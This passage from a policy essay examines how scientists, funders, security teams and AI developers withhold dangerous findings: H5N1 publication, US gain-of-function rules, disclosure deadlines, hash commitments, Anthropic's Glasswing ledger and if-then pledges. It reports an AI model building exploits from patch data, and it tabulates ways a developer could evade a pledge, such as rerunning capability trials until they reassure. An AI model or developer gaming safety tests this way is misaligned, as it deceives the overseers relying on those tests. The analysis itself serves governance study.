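A system for sharing the details only with selected readers would have required someone to decide who could read them. One laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no authority was both able and willing to make that decision. The NSABB mentioned unresolved legal questions without listing them. One was probably export control. A version for selected readers would not have counted as published under American rules, so sending it to a foreign laboratory might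 have required a licence.

The people who most needed the details were also widely scattered. They included health officials in the countries where H5N1 circulates, who would have wanted to know which mutations to look for. The majority feared that those countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hiding useful information. Gregory Breit's committee had an easier task in 1940, because it could mail withheld fission papers to a few American physicists who mostly knew each other. The board had no similar list of readers, so it had to choose between giving the details to everyone and giving them to no one.

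### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials saw an export licence as the only tool available to them, according to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. They relied on European rules about goods and knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Fouchier first said he would submit the revised paper without a licence, but then applied for one under protest. If he had not applied, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

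The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus still challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, which meant that similar Dutch studies would need a permit too, as CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Erasmus had already applied for and received the licence. The appeal therefore did not settle whether a European government can require a licence for a scientific paper.

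The licence was the only legally binding restraint in the case, and it changed the behaviour of a scientist who had announced he would ignore it. It did not stop him for long, because the Dutch government approved the paper a week after the United States dropped its objections.

### From a list of 15 agents to a ban on funding

In March 2012, the NSABB concluded that reviewers should catch dangerous projects early, not when a manuscript is ready. Early review also helps with time inconsistency, because a grant applicant wants the money and does not yet have a striking result to give up. The US government has rewritten its funding conditions repeatedly since 2012.

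| Date | Rule | Research it covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed germs and toxins | Funding agencies weigh the risks and may refuse money |
| February 2013 | Health department's H5N1 framework | Making H5N1 transmissible among mammals through the air | Department reviews each proposal against seven criteria |
| September 2014 | Institutional dual-use policy | The same experiments and agents | Universities and other grantees must review the work |
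| October 2014 | Funding pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new money, with exceptions for urgent needs |
| December 2017 | Health department's framework for enhanced pathogens | Creating or using enhanced viruses that could cause a pandemic | Replaces the pause with case-by-case review |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | A wider range of both categories | Due to start on 6 May 2025 |
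| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Suspends funding until a new policy is in place |
| July 2026 | Current policy | Seven dangerous outcomes, with any biological agent | Bans funding and sends doubtful cases to a new review body |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, which may be harmless. The table shows officials moving from lists of germs towards definitions based on what an experiment might produce. Researchers can easily tell whether a list covers their work, but it misses any germ that isn't on it. A definition based on danger covers more, but people can disagree about whether a project fits it.

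Such a definition also depends on a forecast. The rules of 2013 to 2024 applied to work that experts could "reasonably anticipate" would produce a dangerous pathogen, and some researchers objected that nobody knows a virus's properties before making it. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on forecasts, because the results come only after the experiment has been done. AI developers have the same difficulty predicting what a model will be able to do before they train it.

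From 2017 to 2024, the health department reviewed only four projects under its framework for enhanced pathogens. It approved two with changes, paid for only the less dangerous parts of a third and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if not, most of this research was not being reviewed.

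The 2017 framework required a proposed pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein thinks this was the most important criterion, because creating a virus that would never otherwise have appeared adds a danger while teaching researchers little about real threats. The 2024 policy dropped the criterion, which Epstein found hard to explain.

The 2024 policy hardly had time to operate, because President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before institutions had to start complying. NIH's *Implementation Update* records that the agency withdrew its instructions for following the policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, NIH told grantees that it would consider no exceptions to the suspensions. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the government took more than fourteen months. Some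 people welcomed a harder line, and Reason (2025) noted that critics had long argued the earlier rules failed to stop the most dangerous experiments.

### What a funder can demand and what a breach costs

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the screening between several parties:

1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher decides whether the project could produce one of the seven outcomes and attests to the answer in writing.
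2. If it could, the researcher and a review committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. They later write a full plan for avoiding the danger.
3. The funding agency checks every attestation and sends potential cases to a single independent body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable.
4. If the project goes ahead, the institution reviews it at least once a year. A researcher whose work turns dangerous must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

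The funder can require changes to the experiment, tighter computer security, limits on who enters the laboratory, and notice to journals before the researcher submits a paper. The notice to journals is the main way the policy deals with publication. The policy works chiefly by stopping anyone from producing the dangerous result with federal money, so that there is no result to withhold.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may also attribute the violation to the researcher's employer, which gives universities a reason to police their own staff. Each funding recipient must agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording brings in the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly deceive the government can owe triple its losses.

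The strength of this deterrent depends on how likely officials are to notice a false attestation. The review body may audit at random up to 25% of the attestations that say a project is safe. In an invented example, a laboratory that receives $2 million a year in federal grants would lose $10 million from a five-year exclusion. If the audit were the only way to catch a lie, the laboratory's expected loss would be at most $2.5 million, and it would gain by lying about any result worth more than that. The threat to the whole university is much larger, but a company with no federal life-science funding would lose nothing from the exclusion.

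In an earlier case, NIH attached an unusually clear condition to a grant that supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers had to stop and report if an engineered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain. NIH later said that EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that held the grant, had failed to report such growth promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. In January 2025, years after the experiments, the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years over the late reporting and other failings.

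The 2026 policy was not yet fully working by late November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency issued detailed instructions and the review body existed. The instructions were due in mid-November, but later that month Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change and mentioned no instructions from NIH. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy, 40 projects remained paused in September. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

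That account also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology was more hostile. It said that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Both complaints are about which research triggers the policy, and the missing instructions might partly resolve them.

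Privately funded research is the larger gap. US rules have covered some of it since 2014, when a policy applied to every project on the listed agents at organisations that received federal life-science support, whoever paid for the project, as NIH explained. Under the 2026 policy, such organisations must tell their main federal funder each year about dangerous research that others pay for. An organisation with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. Epstein points out that the executive branch cannot regulate private research without authority from Congress. A government working group is studying the question.

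### Journals and the botulinum sequence

If a funder doesn't stop a dangerous project, a journal editor may be the last person able to stop the paper. In February 2003 a group of editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. They accepted that an editor might occasionally judge a paper's harm to outweigh its benefit to society, and said that such a paper should be changed or not published. They also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. The statement included no common threshold for harm, no shared reviewer and no penalty, so each editor could apply it differently. A rejected author could also try another journal.

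A later case went better than H5N1. In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by researchers at the California Department of Public Health, who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They left out the genetic sequence because no available antitoxin seemed to work against it. By 2015 other researchers had made the sequence public, and tests had shown that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

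The authors were willing to withhold the sequence, a single item they could remove without making the rest of the paper useless. Doctors could learn that the toxin existed without knowing how to make it. The natural time to release the sequence was when a treatment became available. With H5N1, by contrast, health officials would look for the same mutations that an attacker would copy. Secrecy still had a drawback in the botulinum case, because outside researchers could not properly check the claim of a new toxin without the sequence, and the claim turned out to be partly wrong.

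The 2026 policy only suggests that journals consider setting up review procedures and that editors could examine potentially dangerous manuscripts more strictly than usual, so it does not give journals a firmer role.

### Preprint servers

In 2011, Fouchier and Kawaoka needed a journal to reach other biologists. Two years later, bioRxiv opened as a free server for preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. Its staff screen submissions but aim to do so quickly, and authors who expect trouble at a journal can post there instead.

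In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), Sharma, Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much sensitive material reaches the server. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from US and international control lists, which left 2,361. They then had GPT-4.1 score each of the 1,000 most recent three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might widen the range of animals a virus can infect. They flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

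They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, or 23.2%, but keywords had already picked out these papers. If the 1,000 are typical of the 2,361, roughly 550 papers over two years would be flagged, or about 1% of everything on the server. Only 13 papers scored highly in all three groups of criteria, which concerned dual-use research, potential pandemic pathogens and sensitive practical detail.

The scores are not very reliable. Across the three runs, none of the 17 criteria reached the level of agreement statisticians usually want for firm conclusions, and about half fell short of the level for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 gave the screened papers an average score of 1.16, while a second model gave them 0.19, so the number of flagged papers probably depends heavily on the choice of model. Sharma and colleagues also label several criteria inconsistently, which makes the breakdown by type of danger hard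 to trust. No panel of experts checked the results on a large scale.

A comparison with 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keywords had missed was more encouraging, because those papers scored only 0.02 on average. The models can apparently tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones, even if they can't rank the relevant ones well. The study also did not assess full methods sections, where most of the usable detail would be, and a high score does not mean that anyone could do harm with the paper. The study is weak evidence that preprint servers are full of dangerous recipes, but it does suggest that a server could, with little effort, pick out 1% of its papers for a human to read before posting.

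### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have also tried to agree on restraint before anyone can do the dangerous work. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape immune systems and natural predators, because both recognise their targets partly by shape. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. They urged researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for attempts, without strong new evidence that it would be safe.

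The US policy of May 2024 would probably have missed mirror organisms, because it covered modified or revived pathogens but not wholly new ones, as Epstein noted. The 2026 policy's funding ban covers the creation of mirror organisms. According to Huxiu, no government had outlawed the research, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it.

Promising early is much easier than withholding a finished result. No laboratory has a mirror bacterium to publish, no rival is about to produce one, and no student's career depends on it. Builders would also have to solve many separate problems first, which gives funders time to notice. For the same reasons, the case is weak evidence that restraint will last. Restraint will be harder when someone is close to building a mirror bacterium, particularly because mirror molecules have legitimate uses in medicine and the scientists wanted that research to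 continue. Someone will have to decide where that research ends and building a mirror cell begins.

### What would carry over to AI companies

A threat to withdraw research grants would put pressure on university laboratories that study AI, but not on the large developers, which get their money from customers and investors. The 2014 policy offers a more useful model for those developers. It used federal support for some of an institution's work to impose review on all its work with listed agents, and government AI contracts could do the same. Unlike the defense clause on releasing information, this condition would cover every dangerous finding at the company, whoever had paid for the research. A company could still turn down the contract, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that some would.

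Screening before the work starts would also transfer fairly well to AI. Before testing a model for a dangerous ability, a company could state in writing what it expects to find and what it will withhold. An outside body could audit a random sample of the projects the company had declared harmless. The four reviews in seven years are a reason not to rely on the declarations alone.

Sites that host model weights could screen uploads as preprint servers do, but a company could avoid that screening as easily as a journal's by publishing on its own website.

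AI companies have one advantage over the flu researchers in structured access, which lets selected users work with a model without receiving its weights and lets the company cut off anyone who misuses it. This would not help with a method or a discovery, because a company cannot take back what a reader has understood. To share those only with selected readers, a company would need a list of suitable readers and someone with the authority to draw it up, both of which the NSABB lacked in 2012.

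The 2026 biology policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government has listed as a concern. If an AI company with no federal funding used its own model to design a pathogen but never made it in a laboratory, the policy would not require the company to ask anyone before publishing the design.

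## Can deadlines and sealed records make a result easier to hold back?

The researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence could release it once doctors had a treatment. Similarly, when computer security researchers find a flaw that an attacker could exploit, they usually tell whoever can repair it, wait for a fixed period and then publish.

### How coordinated disclosure works

This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and it has three steps:

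1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the product, and says when the details will become public.
2. The vendor checks the report, writes a repair (a patch) and distributes it to users.
3. The finder publishes the details on the set date, even if the vendor has no patch ready.

A finder who wants help can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2000 the center, which the Defense Department funded, announced that it would publish new vulnerabilities within 45 days (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that deadline, with exceptions for active attacks, unusually serious or trivial threats, and flaws that require a change to an established standard. According to CERT/CC's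 *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center first checks the report and may decline to help. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and plans its own publication, so the finder no longer has sole control of the date.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. From 2021, if the patch arrived on time, the team waited up to 30 more days so that users could install it. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero will instead publish 90 days after the report, whenever the patch appears. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. If attackers are already using a flaw, the team publishes after seven days.

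For more than a decade before they set a deadline, Google's researchers let vendors choose the date. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The deadline seems to have helped. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors repaired 1,629 of 1,927 vulnerabilities (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. The average repair time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021 (Schoen, 2022).

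The team that set the deadline reported these figures, and there is no comparison group to show what vendors would have done without it. Schoen also warned that vendors may fix bugs faster when Project Zero reports them than when other people do, because they know the team will publish.

### Why a promise with an end date is easier to keep

A developer that promises never to publish gives up the whole value of a result. One that promises to wait 90 days gives up only what it might lose in that time, mainly the chance that a rival publishes first. Suppose a result is worth G if the company publishes today and nothing if a rival publishes first, which happens at an average rate of h times a year. If the company must wait another T years, its gain from breaking the promise now is

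```
G(1 − e^(−hT))
```

With invented figures of G = $40 million, h = 1 and the earlier 0.5 probability of detection and punishment, the penalty needed to deter a breach is much smaller for a short wait:

| Time left before publication | Gain from publishing now | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | $4.6 million | $9.3 million |
| 90 days | $8.7 million | $17.5 million |
| 1 year | $25.3 million | $50.6 million |
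| No end date | $40 million | $80 million |

The temptation to break the promise also shrinks as the deadline approaches, but a deadline helps less in a close race. If rivals would publish within two months on average, h is 6, and breaking a 90-day promise is worth about $31 million.

The finder also promises to publish when the time is up, and this promise is time-inconsistent too. If day 90 arrives without a patch, the finder may prefer to wait, because publication could expose users to attack. But a vendor that expects the finder to wait has less reason to hurry. Project Zero deals with this by rarely making exceptions and disclosing them publicly. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists five in 12 years. Nobody outside Google enforces the rule, so it depends on the team's reputation.

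The promise to publish on time is the more important one for an AI company that might use danger as an excuse to bury an embarrassing result. Project Zero lets outsiders check this promise by announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerns and when the deadline falls, a practice it began in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). For example, it lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that it reported on 30 October 2026 and will describe by 28 January 2027. An AI developer could keep a similar list of withheld results, though its entries would have to be vaguer. The macOS entry gives attackers little help because everyone assumes that macOS has flaws, but rivals might learn what is possible from the title of a withheld AI method.

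### When an embargo leaks

An embargo is an agreed period during which a few parties share a finding and keep it from everyone else. Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that let programs read data they should not see, needed an unusually long embargo. Project Zero reported them to chip makers on 1 June 2017. Chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies all had to work on repairs, and they agreed to publish together on 9 January 2018.

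Linux developers write their code in public, so outsiders could see them rushing through a large change to how the system protects its memory. On 2 January The Register reported that the change was a response to a serious flaw in Intel processors. The companies published the details the next day, 216 days after the first report and six days before the agreed date. Some vendors had not finished their patches, and according to TechSpot, critics complained that this was too early.

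The embargo had still held for seven months among competing companies, a good result for a secret of that size. It failed because the repair revealed the flaw, which a penalty for leaking would not have prevented. Deliberate or careless leaks become more likely as more parties know the secret. If each party independently has a 1% chance of leaking, ten parties keep the secret about 90% of the time and a hundred only about 37%. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing under embargo raise the risk of leaks and slow patches.

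AI has made it harder to keep a flaw secret once a patch is out. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how Anthropic's model built working attacks from little more than a known flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. One attack took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Silvanovich now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as they see the patch, and thinks that hiding the details afterwards gives users a false sense of security. This weakens Project Zero's older argument that publishing an unpatched flaw does little harm because turning a report into an attack is hard.

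### Sealed envelopes and hash commitments

A researcher who holds back a result may lose the credit for it. A sealed record reduces that risk because it can later prove what the researcher knew and when. In the spring of 1939 Joliot had insisted on publishing, but on 30 October he and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski gave the French Academy of Sciences a sealed note on how to sustain a chain reaction in a material containing uranium. The Academy, which had accepted sealed notes since the eighteenth century, recorded the date, kept the note closed during the war and published it afterwards.

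The envelope works only if people trust the Academy not to open it or swap its contents. A hash commitment removes most of that need for trust. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. To commit to a finding, a researcher would:

1. Write the finding in a file, m.
2. Add a long piece of random text, r.
3. Calculate the hash c = H(m‖r), where ‖ means that one text follows the other, and publish c somewhere that reliably records the date.
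4. Publish m and r when the embargo ends, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with c.

With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from c or find a second file with the same hash. For SHA-3-224, a standard function with a 224-bit output, the best known general way to find two files with the same hash takes about 2¹¹² attempts.

The random text protects findings that are short enough to guess. If m were only "the flaw is in the login page of program X", an outsider could hash the same sentence for a million programs and look for a match. With 256 random bits added, the outsider would have to guess the bits too.

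A matching hash proves that the file existed by the time the researcher published c and has not changed since. It does not prove that the finding is true, that the researcher made it or that nobody else had it earlier. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, the file behind a hash could be empty. A researcher could also commit to several contradictory claims and later open only the correct one, so outsiders need a complete list of the hashes. A hash also cannot force anyone to open it on time or stop the researcher from publishing early.

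A sealed record also does not entirely remove the race for credit. GCHQ could show after 1997 that its staff had invented public-key cryptography first, but by then the outsiders who published it had been famous for two decades. If a sealed record preserved half the value of a result that a rival published first, it would halve the gains in the table above for promises with an end date. It would not change the gains for a promise that never ends, because the researcher could never open the record.

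### Project Glasswing in 2026

Anthropic used both deadlines and hashes for vulnerabilities its Claude models found. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It limited access to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before similar models became widely available. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues therefore described several only in outline and published SHA-3 hashes of the full documents. They promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

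Anthropic later opened a public ledger of hashes, which it says held 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry at first shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has reported the flaw, and the project's name after the disclosure period. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how to check a published document against its hash and says the company never removes hashes. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash, so an outsider who wants proof of a date needs an independent copy of the page. The company can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, leaving outsiders with only the hash and date.

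The ledger did let outsiders notice delays. About three weeks after it opened, Garrity wrote *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* for the security company VulnCheck. He counted ten unrevealed findings past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. He also found the policy confusing, because one clause committed Anthropic to giving details as soon as a patch came out, while under another it would generally wait 45 days.

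Anthropic acknowledged in November that it still had not published some serious flaws that were past the deadline. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) gave the maintainers another 30 days. For flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027, it also shortened the deadlines to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic made this change because other people's models were increasingly finding the same flaws. Garrity had already pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, found and repaired before Anthropic reported it.

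Anthropic kept these flaws secret past its deadline for publishing them. The delays may have been right for users, since the maintainers had more reports than they could handle, but they show that the deadline did not bind Anthropic. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes the deadlines as targets and reserves the right to adjust them, and no outsider can penalize the company for missing them. The time limit also starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that process, partly because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report more.

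At first, a stricter rule required the Glasswing partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May, Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic said partners had originally asked for the confidentiality terms. Wider sharing probably helped people defend their systems.

### What if there is no patch?

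AI researchers borrowed much of their language about publication from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown University students who replicated the model, argued that OpenAI's delay was too long because software researchers often wait only about a month. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines the comparison more closely.

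Shevlane and Dafoe argued that whether publication makes people safer depends on how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. It helps attackers less if they would have found the result anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders more if an effective repair exists and they can distribute it cheaply. Disclosing a software flaw usually favors defenders, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Disclosing a flaw in mechanical locks helps defenders less, because the locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the whole system.

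Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often more like the locks, because it can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no update can change that. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but companies would have to monitor calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

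The 2026 record fits part of this argument. Claude's findings were mostly ordinary software flaws, so the usual routine of private reports and patches made sense, but even there repairs did not keep up. By 2 November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 12%. Project Zero's rate is much higher, but the two are not fairly comparable, because many of Anthropic's reports were recent, some had no independent check, and many went to volunteers. Still, it is less safe to assume that a patch will arrive within weeks when one company can report thousands of flaws in a few months. Attackers are also more likely to find the same flaws, which leaves less time for repairs and, on Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, reduces the benefit of secrecy.

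Anthropic set dates for publishing the flaws but none for releasing the model, Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make that version generally available. No single patch would protect against a model that can keep finding new flaws. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that AI developers privately tell each other about risks and remedies, as software companies do. That could work for a weakness in a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can change the model for every user at once. It would work less well for published weights, because people who have already downloaded them can ignore the update.

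The Glasswing record provides little evidence about the social harms that most worried Shevlane and Dafoe, since none of these findings involved cloned voices or mass-produced propaganda. For such harms, or for a pathogen design with no treatment, the result may be as dangerous at the deadline as it was on the first day. The developer must then publish anyway or extend the embargo, and if it keeps extending, its promise again has no end date.

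## How far does a public if-then pledge bind a company?

Anthropic could miss its own deadlines for publishing software flaws because little except its reputation held it to them. Much of what AI developers promise about dangerous models also depends on their reputations. Many of these promises are if-then pledges, which are public promises to take a stated step if a stated capability or risk appears.

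### The parts of a pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then pledges in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Such a pledge needs a capability, a test that detects it, a required step and a deadline for taking that step. In Karnofsky's version, the protections must be ready before the developer deploys the model, or even stores it, rather than by a calendar date.

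In his main example, the capability is giving advice good enough to help a malicious person make and release a chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. With the advice, they would have more than, say, a 10% chance of success. A developer with such a model would have to make sure that determined users could not get the advice and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights.

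People who disagree about when the models covered by an if-then pledge will arrive can still agree on the pledge, because the company gives up little until then. But this also makes the pledge harder to keep, since most of the sacrifice comes after the company has taken credit for the pledge.

Karnofsky wrote mainly about deploying and securing models. An invented pledge about publication might read:

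> If a method we discover would let people with a computing degree but no security experience shut down a hospital's network, and at least 2 of 20 such people do so on a replica within a month, we will not publish the method, its code or the weights of a model trained to use it until 90 days after hospitals can install a defence.

This is more exact than most real pledges, yet a company could evade every part of it.

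| Part | In the sample pledge | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Novices could shut down a hospital's network | Publish a method that works on power stations, or one that only trained hackers could use |
| Test | At least 2 of 20 novices succeed on a replica | Never run the trial, give the novices poor instructions, or repeat the trial until few succeed |
| Required step | No publication of the method, code or weights | Publish an outline from which specialists can work out the rest |
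| Deadline | 90 days after hospitals can install a defence | Publish before the trial ends, or count a defence that few hospitals can afford |

Even an honest company could get a misleading test result. If each novice had a 20% chance of success, twice the threshold, fewer than 2 of the 20 would still succeed in about 7% of trials. A company that ran the trial five times and reported only the most reassuring result would have about a 30% chance of avoiding its obligations under the pledge.

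Better drafting would close some of these gaps. The company could promise to withhold every result in the field until the trial ends, and announce each trial beforehand so that it couldn't hide trials whose results it disliked. But better drafting won't help if the company can rewrite the pledge the day before it publishes.

### What current frameworks promise

No major developer's framework appears to contain a promise to withhold research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. It identifies nine common elements, none of which is about withholding methods or findings. Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight do so for halting development. A company could secure its model's weights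 and delay its release while still publishing the methods used to build it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does not commit the company to withhold anything from publication. It allows Anthropic to redact its regular reports on the risks of its models to protect trade secrets or public safety, but does not require it to.

Model weights are a partial exception. A rule against deploying a dangerous model without safeguards can also prevent a company from publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Karnofsky discussed an explicit rule that would bar developers from openly releasing a model with a dangerous capability. He left open whether that would be wise, given the benefits of open models.

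Before publishing its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained the model for biological and cyber misuse to test how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) concludes that the model still fell short of the "high" capability level in the company's framework. OpenAI then released the weights, so the case doesn't show what it would have done if the model had reached that level.

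### How reputation can act as a bond

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) how a promise can hold when no court will enforce it. A seller who promises high quality can save money once by delivering something worse. But if customers pay enough above cost, the seller can expect years of extra profit, which it would lose if customers discovered the cheating and left. The seller keeps the promise as long as the present value of that future profit exceeds the gain from cheating. A company's reputational bond is the future income and trust it would lose by breaking its promise.

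Suppose a developer that breaks a publication pledge loses income of L a year for N years, if people notice and can show that the pledge applied. With p as the chance of that, r as the rate at which the company discounts future income, and G as the gain from publishing, the pledge holds while

```
p × L × [1 − (1 + r)^(−N)] / r  >  G
```

The table uses the earlier figures of G = $40 million and p = 0.5. The other numbers are also invented.

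| Income lost each year, L | Years of loss, N | Discount rate, r | Expected loss | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | No end | 10% | $60 million | Yes |
| $12 million | 5 | 10% | $23 million | No |
| $12 million | No end | 30% | $20 million | No |
| $24 million | 5 | 10% | $45 million | Yes |

Reputation binds a company less if customers forget quickly or if the company is impatient. AI developers may be unusually impatient, because a company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry has little reason to worry about its reputation six years from now.

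But the largest developers have a lot to lose. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If a broken pledge cut that value by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, 375 times the $40 million gain in the example. The company had listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors, as *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) noted.

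Recruits can also punish a company by turning down its offers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that many candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company, but it is plausible because a few hundred researchers in the field are very hard to replace.

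### Does the market punish this kind of breach?

Research on other industries suggests that the size of the loss depends on who gets hurt. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and about three more when the news came out. They attributed $2.71 of the extra loss to damaged reputation and $0.36 to expected legal penalties.

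By contrast, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found little reputational penalty beyond the legal ones in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), which covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Share prices fell when the news broke, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost.

This is probably because investors who catch a company lying have to decide whether to trust it with more money. Most people living downstream from a polluting factory are not its customers or lenders, so they have no business to take away.

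A dangerous publication, like pollution, would mostly harm people who are not the company's customers. If a developer published a method that helped someone attack a hospital, its customers might well find the method useful. This suggests that a company that broke a publication pledge would lose little beyond any fine.

There are two reasons to expect a larger loss. Customers might be among the victims, for example if the company published a way to break into software they run. And a company that has presented itself to investors, governments and recruits as the careful one would show, by breaking its pledge, that its statements are unreliable, which is closer to false accounting. Putting a publication pledge in documents that investors rely on would therefore strengthen it. All this is an inference from two studies of ordinary listed companies some decades ago, neither of which included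 an AI developer.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

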